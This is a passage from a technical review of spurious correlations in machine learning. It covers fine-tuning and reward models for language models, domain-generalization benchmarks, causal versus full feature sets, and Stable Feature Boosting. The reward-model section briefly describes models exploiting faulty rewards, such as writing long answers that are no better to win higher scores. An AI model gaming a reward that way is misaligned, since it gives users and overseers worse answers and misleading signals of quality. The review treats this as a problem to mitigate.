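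*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, DPO uses pairs of better and worse answers, and KTO uses answers labelled individually as good or bad. The tasks covered mathematics, following instructions and answering questions about documents, with the degree of spurious correlation set to 10% or 90%. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was best on every task. Neither pretraining nor the choice of fine-tuning method therefore reliably protected the models from spurious correlations.

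Grammar can also be a noisy feature. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that when a sentence structure appears mostly with one subject area in the training data, language models come to rely on this link and do worse when the structure appears with another subject. The findings for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because those models' training data might not contain the link, and the paper did not test reasoning models. It is therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

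Sometimes the noisy feature is part of the answer itself. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers data in which every answer to one kind of task also displays a particular persona. With $T$ for the task content of an answer and $V$ for the persona, the fine-tuning loss is approximately

$$E[-\log p(T)] + E[-\log p(V \mid T)].$$

Before fine-tuning, the model treats the persona and the task as almost independent. If it gives the persona a probability of 1%, the second term starts at $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$, which pushes the model strongly towards the persona. The model can reduce this term by adopting the persona for this task only or for every task, and data from a single task cannot distinguish the two.

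Here $S$ is the content of the request, $Y$ is the whole answer, including the persona $V$, and the environments are again fine-tuning and later use. If users want a different persona for the same request, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, which is a conditional shift. If they want a different persona only for other tasks, the shift is a covariate shift without overlap.

The paper proves that the persona can be identified without labels under three assumptions. One is that the pretrained model assigns low probability to spurious correlations. This fits an unusual persona but would not fit cows on grass, a pairing that a pretrained model already considers likely.

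### Reward models

Developers often train language models to produce answers that people prefer. They first collect comparisons between pairs of answers and train a reward model to score them. A common formula for the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. The language model then learns to write answers with high rewards. In these comparisons, $S$ is which answer is better, $V$ is which is longer and $Y$ is which one people prefer. The environments are the original comparisons and the answers that the reward model scores later.

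People may judge answers only by quality, even though better answers happen to be longer in the training data. A change in this correlation between length and quality is then a covariate shift. The language model can cause this shift by learning to write long answers that are no better. If some people prefer length for its own sake and others don't, moving from one group to the other is a conditional shift.

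*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines the goal precisely. Let $T(z)$ be a question and answer as they would be if the length were $z$ and nothing else had changed. A reward model is invariant to length if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad\text{for all } z, z'.$$

One approach is to add pairs of answers that differ only in length and label them as ties. Suppose that the better answer wins 75% of the original comparisons and the longer one wins 90%, as in the two-bit example. With $S$ (quality) and $V$ (length) coded as 1 or $-1$, the best-fitting reward difference is $1.10S + 2.20V$, so a long, poor answer beats a short, good one. Adding one tied pair per original comparison changes this to about $0.91S + 0.74V$, and quality outweighs length. With ten tied pairs per comparison, it is about $1.05S + 0.11V$. The tied pairs help because they add information that the original comparisons lack, namely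 that length alone should not matter.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses ties in a similar way. Its method, Crome, creates pairs of answers that differ in a real aspect of quality and labels the better one the winner. It also takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Both answers are now useless, so neither should get a higher reward for features such as bullet points.

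*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests a related remedy, which adds examples that teach reward models to disfavour a feature such as length, jargon or vagueness, along with ordinary comparisons to limit side effects. Fine-tuning on these data substantially reduced the models' excess preference for all five features tested, most of all for jargon and vagueness. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together also helped on all three without reducing quality. This suggests that the models could already detect quality but gave too much weight to the other features. However, teaching a model to disfavour a feature could go too far, since some questions need a long or technical answer.

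A different method, CausalRM, separates the parts of the model's internal representation that should affect the reward from those that should not. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) grouped answers to math problems by length and found that CausalRM's average reward barely differed between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This result is encouraging, but the groups contain different answers, so it doesn't show that lengthening a particular answer would leave its reward unchanged.

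*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards but did not eliminate it, because the individual models often made the same errors.

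## Which remedies do best when they are tested side by side?

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from their inventors, who tend to tune their own method carefully but may run older methods with default settings or a smaller network. Such details can affect the results more than the choice of method does. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds in one paper and 85.5% in another, a larger difference than JTT, EIIL or DFR made in the papers that introduced them.

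A fair comparison gives every method the same network, data and number of tries at finding good settings. It also needs a rule for choosing among those tries without using the test environment. The choice of rule matters more here than in most of machine learning, because the obvious rule favours models that rely on noisy features.

### Choosing settings without the test environment

The obvious rule, keeping the model with the highest accuracy on a random held-out part of the training data, can select a model that relies on a spurious feature. Suppose an analyst runs IRM on the two-bit example with 20 different penalties, and some of the models follow $V$ while others follow $S$. On held-out data from the two training environments, the models that follow $V$ are right 85% of the time and those that follow $S$ 75%. The analyst therefore picks a model that follows $V$, which will be right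 10% of the time in the test environment, and discards the models from the stronger penalties, where IRM may have worked perfectly.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares this rule with two others. One is leave-one-environment-out validation, which trains on all but one of the training environments, measures accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each. In the two-bit example it still favours $V$, because a model trained in the first environment is right 80% of the time in the second if it follows $V$ and 75% if it follows $S$. Leaving one environment out also gives IRM only one to train on, so its penalty has nothing to compare. Leave-one-environment-out validation is more useful when the training environments include one where the correlation reverses.

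The other option is to choose settings by accuracy in the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it shows whether good settings exist. To limit the advantage it gives, they allow only 20 tries per method and evaluate only the final model from each training run. They also argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

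### DomainBed

Their software, DomainBed, applied all three rules to nine methods on seven image datasets. It hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest and measured accuracy in the hidden one. It tried 20 random settings of each method per hidden environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows five of the methods. Group DRO here treats each environment as a group, so it doesn't use labels for $V$. CORAL and MMD train the network's internal features to have similar distributions in every environment.

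| Method | All seven datasets, tuned on training environments | All seven, tuned on test environment | Colored MNIST, tuned on training environments | Colored MNIST, tuned on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |

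Under all three rules, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the previous best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network (ResNet50), random changes to the training images and careful tuning, and note that other methods might improve with the same changes.

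The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three environments, each hidden from training in turn, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. When either of the first two is hidden, the training data include the third, where the correlation is reversed. Colour then agrees with the label in about half of the pooled data, so an ordinarily trained model should rely on shape and be right 75% of the time. When the reversed environment is hidden, the model should rely on colour and be right 10% of the time. These three accuracies average 53%, close to the 52.0% that DomainBed found. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the same pattern, with high accuracy in the first two environments and poor accuracy in the reversed one.

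IRM's average of 70.2% means it scored above 10% in the reversed environment, because otherwise the other two environments would have had to average more than 100%. IRM can therefore learn to use shape, but the selection rules that don't use test data didn't pick the settings that make it do so. Its advantage was limited to this dataset. On the other six, IRM averaged 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%, even with tuning on the test environment.

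Changing the training data can help more than changing the method. The TCRI paper added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, the usual methods still did much worse in the environment where the correlation between colour and label was reversed than in the others. When the correlation was also reversed in the new environment, their worst accuracy came much closer to their typical accuracy.

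### WILDS and the replies

WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of shifts that arose in practice, such as those between satellite images from different years and regions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists WILDS and DomainBed among several independent benchmarks that together gave mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the specialised methods. Results on WhyShift, a benchmark of tabular data that came after WILDS, were much the same.

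One possible explanation for these results is that the methods don't achieve what they aim for. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many of them learn internal features that are invariant across the training environments but not in new ones. In that case, solving the training objective more accurately would not help. The data may also be the cause. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much the environments differ before blaming an algorithm, since similar environments may not contain enough information for any method to succeed.

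Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual test procedure may leak information about the test data. For example, a network pretrained on a huge photo collection may already have learned from pictures much like the test ones, which would make every method look more robust than it is.

### Benchmarks that cannot show a benefit

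A more fundamental reply is that many of the benchmarks don't test for reliance on noisy features. Consider models for the two-bit example that follow $V$ in a randomly chosen share $q$ of cases and $S$ in the rest. Suppose that $V$ agrees with $Y$ in 85% of the training data and in a share $p$ of the test data. Then

$$\text{training accuracy} = 0.75 + 0.10\,q, \qquad \text{test accuracy} = 0.75 + (p - 0.75)\,q.$$

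If $p$ is 0.8, each point of accuracy gained in training by relying on $V$ adds half a point in the test environment, and the model that ignores $V$ completely has the lowest test accuracy, at 75%. If $p$ is 0.1, each point gained in training lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points, and the model that ignores $V$ has the highest test accuracy. The correlation between $V$ and $Y$ is unstable in both cases, but on a benchmark with $p = 0.8$, removing $V$ can only lower a method's test accuracy.

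At $p = 0.8$, models that do better in training environments also do better in new ones, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a change of environment reveals reliance on noisy features, and show that strong accuracy on the line should not appear when they hold. One such condition, given in the related paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the correlation between the noisy features and the response has to reverse or become weak enough. In the two-bit example, weak enough means $p$ below 0.75.

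Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they checked, meaning that models that did better in the training environments also tended to do better in new ones. The datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. DomainBed's averages are therefore weak evidence that removing noisy features is useless, since using those features may never have lowered a model's accuracy on most of its datasets. The averages are still good evidence that the specialised methods helped little on those datasets.

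*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations. Otherwise a benchmark can miss a model's reliance on them. One model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. It would look accurate on a test set full of treated patients, and the problem would show up only in tests on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

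Accuracy on the line doesn't prove that a benchmark is unsuitable. If the models all ignore $V$ and differ only in how well they recognise $S$, those that are more accurate in one environment will also be more accurate in the other, even when $p$ is 0.1. The pattern is therefore not much evidence about the benchmark unless the models differ in how much they rely on $V$.

A benchmark's average can also hide useful test cases. Suppose that $V$ agrees with $Y$ in 95% of cases in one part of the test set, which makes up 70% of the total, and in 40% of the rest. Overall agreement is then 78.5%, so relying on $V$ raises average accuracy, although it sharply lowers accuracy on the remaining 30%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets like this, in which models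 with higher training accuracy do worse. Some made up more than half of the test set. A search for this pattern would probably find a few such cases by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for subsets this large.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

The best method on one spurious-correlation benchmark can be among the worst on another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared results for 22 methods that Yang, Zhang and colleagues had published in 2023. DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++. Across all the methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy on NICO++. But DFR did 11 points better than Group DRO on the fox-and-wolf task that Yadav and colleagues took from NICO++, so the ranking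 can change even between tasks from the same collection.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark.

- Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- Benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly.

Checking the last requirement takes a measure of how much the spurious correlation contributes to the difficulty of a task. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with equal weight on every group, and compare how well the two explain the correct labels $Y_{\text{worst}}$ of the worst test group:

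$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, \text{ordinary model})}.$$

A large $K$ means that balancing the groups helps a lot. As a check, Bell and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, which had the same $K$ as the original. $K$ can only measure harm that balancing repairs, but replacing reweighting with Group DRO gave almost identical results.

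The table shows their results for seven image benchmarks. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups under ordinary training. ImageNetBG contains ImageNet photographs for studying the effect of backgrounds, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups (points) | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | DFR | 87.8% |
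| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | CBLoss | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | LISA | 87.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | LISA | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | ReSample | 80.0% |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | CRT | 78.2% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | Focal | 37.8% |

No method came first on more than two of the seven datasets. ImageNetBG failed all three requirements. Ordinary training did almost equally well on every group, so a remedy had little to improve. The low $K$ for NICO++ suggests that its difficulty comes mostly from something other than a spurious correlation. This fits the results in *NICO++* (2023), which introduced the dataset and measured more covariate shift and less concept shift in it than in eight other datasets.

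Bell and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI, the language task with negation words, fails the third requirement, but this conclusion is less certain. $K$ depends on the type of model, and they acknowledge that values from image networks and language models are not comparable. The study included only two language benchmarks.

ReSample, ReWeight, CRT and Group DRO combined high worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks. ReSample and ReWeight simply balance the data, and CRT retrains the classifier on balanced data. This agrees with the earlier finding by Idrissi and colleagues that simple balancing is hard to beat when every method gets equal tuning.

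### A comparison with very little data

These benchmarks mostly have hundreds or thousands of examples to learn from, whereas a hospital might have only a few images that contradict the usual correlation. Delzer and Bender tested five methods under such conditions in 2026. Each of their five datasets has a two-class response and one noisy feature.

- Squares: the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the noisy feature.
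- CelebA Smiling: whether a person is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark.
- CelebA Blond: whether a person is blond, with gender.
- Camelyon17: whether tissue contains cancer, with the colour cast of each hospital's images.
- Follicles: the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size.

The first four datasets come in two versions, which makes nine tasks in total. In the symmetric version, the noisy feature matches the response in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly on the noisy feature, and 98% of the other class has the same value of it. Except in Follicles, the training set has 800 images, with only eight in each minority group, and the validation set has two from each minority group.

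Each method starts from the same ResNet-18 network, trained in the ordinary way without pretraining, and tries to correct it. Two of the five methods are DFR and Group DRO. Another two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for the noisy feature inside the network. They use labels for $V$ to find a direction $v$ in the internal features $a$ that corresponds to it. P-ClArC removes the part of $a$ that lies along $v$. RR-ClArC leaves $a$ in place but adds a penalty to the loss for any change in the output $f$ along that direction:

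$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training images.

1. Use an image generator to alter each picture slightly until the network changes its answer.
2. Ask a teacher whether the correct answer has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the altered picture to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the last layer on the enlarged dataset.

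If the network relies on the watermark, for example, the generator may change the watermark instead of the smile. The altered picture becomes a new example of the rare combination. The table gives averages over the nine tasks. Every method that needs labels for $V$ had correct ones.

| Method | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy | Tasks with the highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
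| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0 |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

CFKD did best overall, but the comparison favoured it. CFKD relies on a teacher, which in practice would be a human expert. Delzer and Bender instead used a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which gave CFKD information about the minority groups that the other methods lacked. Bender also co-invented CFKD. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 task, average accuracy with CFKD stayed at 75.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find the cause, because judging the altered tissue images takes expert knowledge.

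DFR was at a disadvantage because it works best with held-out data, but here it had to reuse training images. In most tasks the network already classified these perfectly, so retraining had almost nothing to correct. On Follicles, which has 93 training images in its smallest group, DFR reached 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Group DRO usually trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that already relied on $V$.

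The methods were also tuned to different degrees. The two ClArC methods got wide searches, Group DRO got five values of its main setting, and DFR used fixed settings. With so little validation data, a wide search can do harm. A model that is right on 40% of a minority group has a 16% chance of classifying both of the group's validation images correctly. Among 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one gets both right is 97%. On Follicles, the search selected a version of P-ClArC with 76.6% test accuracy, although changing one setting would have given 81.1%.

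Delzer and Bender also repeated the tests without correct labels for $V$. They grouped the images with SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions that influence the network's answers. SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine tasks. On Follicles, its labels reduced RR-ClArC's accuracy from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network. CFKD does not need these labels, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the noisy feature is.

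### Matching the method to the dataset

If no method is best everywhere, the choice could depend on the dataset. Bell and colleagues suggest computing $K$ for the new dataset, finding the benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. On five of the eight, the method chosen this way did at least as well as those chosen by average performance over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. Most of the gains were small. For MetaShift, the closest benchmark was Colored MNIST, where LISA did best, but LISA reached 72.3% accuracy on MetaShift, compared with 80.0% for ReSample. Computing $K$ also requires labels for the noisy feature.

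Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, train a classifier to use a dataset's characteristics to predict which methods will do well on it. For training data, they build many datasets with different types and degrees of shift and record which methods do well on each. The classifier can then rank the methods for a new dataset without training any of them first. In tests on artificial data, images and text, it identified methods that performed well on shifts and datasets that were not in its training data.

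Using a selector could save a lot of computation, but it can't supply information that the data lack. In the pooled two-bit example, where either $S$ or $V$ could be the stable feature, a selector would have to make the same recommendation in both cases. Its success therefore depends on whether future shifts resemble those it was trained on.

### Where stable learning stands

The first release of DomainBed included no stable-learning method. Delzer and Bender tested neither a stable-learning method nor IRM. In WhyShift, DWR showed no clear gain over gradient-boosted trees. Most of the favourable evidence for stable learning comes from papers by its developers.

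On PACS, StableNet reached 84.7% accuracy with the small ResNet-18 network, compared with 79.9% for ordinary training. But a year earlier, ordinary training had reached 85.7% in DomainBed with a larger network and careful tuning. With the same changes, StableNet might keep its five-point advantage, or the advantage might shrink or disappear.

A fair test would give stable learning, invariance methods and group balancing the same base model, number of tuning trials and rule for choosing hyperparameters. Stable learning assumes that $P(Y \mid S, V)$ stays the same across environments, so the test would need both datasets that violate this assumption, such as Colored MNIST, and datasets that satisfy it but where the model omits a term. The comparison should also list which methods had environment labels, labels for $V$ or neither, because they need different information.

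The table compares the families on these points. Where possible, the evidence comes from tests with equal tuning.

| Family | Data needed | Shift it can handle | Main failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, well tuned | One pooled dataset | Covariate shift, if the model can express and learn the true relation | Follows $V$ when $V$ predicts better in training | No rival's average was over one point higher in DomainBed |
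| Invariance (ICP, IRM, FAIR) | Several environments with different links between $V$ and $Y$ | Covariate or conditional shift, if the link between $S$ and $Y$ is stable | Too few or too similar environments; choosing settings on training data | IRM 70.2%, ordinary training 58.5% on Colored MNIST, both tuned on the test environment |
| Balancing known groups (subsampling, Group DRO, DFR) | Labels for $V$ on some or all examples | Changes in the link between $V$ and $Y$ | Very small groups; noisy features without labels | Group DRO 86.9%, ordinary training 79.7% on the worst group of CelebA |
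| Guessing the groups (JTT, EIIL) | Usually some labels for $V$, for tuning | Changes in the link between $V$ and $Y$ | The first model may rely on $S$ instead of $V$ | JTT 74.1%, ordinary training 73.5% on the worst group, averaged over four datasets |
| Creating new images (CFKD, generated backgrounds) | An image generator, plus a teacher or a description of $V$ | Changes in the link between $V$ and $Y$ | Poor images that are hard to detect | CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of nine small tasks |
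| Stable learning (DWR, SRDO, SVI, StableNet) | One environment with good overlap | Covariate shift | Small effective sample size; conditional shift | DWR cut stability error by 94% in a simulation with ten features |

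## Is it ever better to keep the noisy features?

A noisy feature lowers a model's error where its correlation with the response holds and raises that error where the correlation reverses, so whether to keep the feature depends on where the model will be used. In their paper on misspecified models, Kuang and colleagues accept that removing the unstable part of the coefficients makes predictions worse on data similar to the training set. Their method, DWR, performed worse than least squares on such data.

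### How far the correlation can change

The omitted-term example shows how large a change it takes before keeping $V$ does harm. There, $Y = S^2$, $V = c(S^2-1)$ plus noise with variance 1, and a linear model trained at $c = 1$ predicts $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}V$. At any other value of $c$, its mean squared error is

$$2\Big(1 - \frac{2c}{3}\Big)^2 + \frac{4}{9}.$$

Without $V$, the model always predicts 1 and its error is 2 in every environment. Setting the formula equal to 2 and solving for $c$ shows that keeping $V$ is better when $c$ is between 0.18 and 2.82.

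| $c$ in the new environment | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with $V$ | 6 | 2.44 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 2.44 |
| Error without $V$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

So $c$ can fall by four fifths before dropping $V$ becomes the better choice. Keeping $V$ adds only 0.44 to the error if the link disappears ($c = 0$), but adds 4 if the link fully reverses. The model also predicts badly at $c = 3$, where $V$ is a better predictor than before but the old slope is far too steep.

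Suppose $c$ will be either 1 or $-1$. Keeping $V$ then has a lower expected error than removing it if the chance of $c = 1$ is above 75%. At exactly 75%, both options have an expected error of 2, but halving the slope on $V$ to 1/3 lowers the expected error to 1.67. An analyst who expects occasional reversals may therefore do better to shrink the coefficient than to remove the feature. The analyst doesn't need to make this choice if they can add $S^2$ to the model.

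### Standing in for an unmeasured cause

Sometimes no such repair exists, because the missing term depends on an unrecorded variable. In Zuo and Wang's running example, $Y = C_1 + C_2$ plus noise and $X = C_1 - C_2$ plus noise, where $C_1$ is unrecorded and all variances equal 1. No function of $C_2$ could replace the information about $C_1$ in $X$.

If the mean of $C_1$ is zero in the training data, the best model with both features predicts $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5X$, and the best model with only the recorded cause predicts $C_2$. The table applies Zuo and Wang's error formulas to these two models.

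| Change in the new environment | Error with $C_2$ only | Error with $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in $X$, variance 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra noise in $X$, variance 8 | 2 | 3.5 |

In the second row, the model restricted to a true cause is less stable than the model that uses $X$. Its predictions do not respond to the change in $C_1$, whereas $X$ rises with $C_1$ and corrects half of the error. The last two rows show the risk of keeping $X$: once the extra noise in $X$ has a variance above 2, the model would do better without it.

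Reddy and colleagues prove more generally that if a feature carries information about a hidden common cause of the other features and the response, adding it reduces the dependence of $Y$ on the environment given the features. They assume that environments differ only in the distribution of the hidden cause, so the result does not cover a change in the proxy itself, such as a hospital replacing the device that measures $X$.

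### Causal features against all features

Real datasets usually lack some causes of the response, so this argument predicts that models restricted to causal features will often do poorly. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested such models on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a dataset that divides naturally into environments.

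They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the response and it is hard to argue that the response affects it. The arguably causal features included these, plus features with plausible but uncertain effects on the response and features where causation might run both ways. Where possible, they also identified anti-causal features, which are effects of the response.

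For diabetes, with environments defined by race, four of the 25 features were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal group had 17 features, including obesity, diet and exercise, whose causal role is less clear because a diagnosis can change how people live. The six anti-causal features included high blood pressure and heart disease.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, tuning every method on data from the training environments. Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and new ones on all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last.

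Restricting the features did not make accuracy more stable either. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between environments with all the features than with only the causal ones. It fell less with the causal features only when predicting hospital deaths, because the model predicted the more common outcome for every patient.

Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments on all five tasks, even though the anti-causal features alone did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments and did extremely badly in new ones on two of the tasks. On the eight tasks with enough environments to run IRM and REx, neither method ever outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

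Reddy and colleagues used the same groups of features on eight tabular datasets and averaged the results over random settings instead of tuning the models. XGBoost's accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them, so nearly all the gain came from features that may well be causes. A simple neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features (73.8% against 73.3%).

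### Doubts about the comparison

The cautious definition of "causal" left some models with very few features, so the comparison is partly between using few features and using many. The causal model for predicting deaths in hospital used five features out of 7,491, and on seven of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly predicted the more common class.

Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these feature sets beat the full set. The exception was a task about whether students answer questions correctly, where dropping the skill being tested improved accuracy in new environments, although the skill is clearly a cause. The random-subset test is convincing for the task with seven features,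 which has only 127 possible subsets. For the voting task, with 54 features, 500 subsets are a negligible fraction of the possible subsets.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) objects that the "causal" features were often the unstable ones. The paper re-examines the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and full models. In the income data, place of birth and race had some of the largest changes in their relation to the response, while many non-causal features had almost none. The paper concludes that either the features were sorted incorrectly or there were unmeasured causes. The second explanation fits the running example. But the paper measures each feature separately, so some of the changes may be like that of grass in the two photo albums.

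A further objection is that the test environments may not have differed in the way that matters. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data,

$$y = ax + s\,b^{T}r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ holds the non-causal ones, and $s$ is 1 in training. The model with all the features did better in a test environment with $s = 1$ and worse in one with $s = -1$. If the features are independent with variance 1, the errors are easy to work out for other values. The full model's excess error is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ and the causal model's to $s^2$, so the full model wins whenever $s$ is above one half.

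*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly requires that a benchmark's spurious correlations reverse or weaken enough. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, the causal features did best only under a strong shift. They don't dispute the theory, but they argue that its assumptions rarely hold in tables like these. They also argue that its supporters should find real datasets where causal features do best, and they suggest two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients treated outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's record system.

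They argue that using all the features succeeds because the best classifier in one environment is also the best in another if the second is a positive reweighting of the first. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, which is covariate shift with overlap. It fails when the weights also depend on the response. In the two-bit example, positive weights based on $V$ and $Y$ turn the first training environment into the test environment, and the best classifier changes from predicting $V$ to predicting its opposite.

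The 16 tasks are therefore good evidence that discarding every feature without a clear causal role is a poor default for tabular data, but they provide much less evidence about what to do when a reversal is likely.

### Relearning the noisy features without labels

A model could avoid the choice if it knew how $V$ relates to $Y$ in the new environment. In the test environment of the two-bit example, following $S$ is right 75% of the time, but predicting the opposite of $V$ is right 90% of the time. A sample of labelled records would be enough to learn this relationship. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) presents Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), a method that learns it from unlabelled records by using predictions from $S$ in place of labels.

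The method assumes that $P(Y \mid S)$ is the same in every environment, that $S$ and $V$ are independent given $Y$ within each environment, and that $S$ has at least some relation to $Y$ in the new environment. For a response that is 0 or 1, it works as follows.

1. Use several training environments to learn a stable predictor with a method such as IRM, along with noisy features that are independent of the stable ones given $Y$. Calibrate the predictor so that its probabilities match the observed frequencies.
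2. In the new environment, give each record a pseudo-label $\hat Y$, which is 1 with the probability that the stable predictor assigns.
3. Estimate how often the pseudo-labels are right in each class, $\epsilon_0 = P(\hat Y = 0 \mid Y = 0)$ and $\epsilon_1 = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1)$. The stable probabilities are enough for this.
4. Train a model to predict $\hat Y$ from $V$, and correct its output for the errors in the pseudo-labels:

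$$P(Y=1 \mid V) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid V) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

5. Add the two predictions on the log-odds scale, and subtract the log-odds of $P(Y=1)$ so as not to count the overall frequency twice.

In the two-bit test environment, the pseudo-labels are right 62.5% of the time in each class. Among records with $V = 1$, 40% have the pseudo-label 1. The correction gives $(0.40 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.10$, the true share. A model trained on weak pseudo-labels can therefore be more accurate than the labels, because their errors are unrelated to $V$ within each class. But when $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are known, estimating this share from randomly drawn pseudo-labels takes about 43 times as many records as with true labels. In practice, SFB trains on the stable probabilities instead of random draws, which reduces the factor to about nine.

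The formula depends heavily on the second assumption. Suppose instead that $V$ is a copy of $S$ with 10% of its values flipped, so that it adds no information to $S$. Among records with $V=1$, 70% have the pseudo-label 1, and the correction gives 1.3, which the algorithm cuts to 1. The model therefore assigns probability 1 to $Y=1$ whenever $V=1$, although the true probability is 70%.

The table shows accuracy in the new environment. In both simulations, $V$ agreed with $Y$ much more often than $S$ did during training, and the relation reversed in the test.

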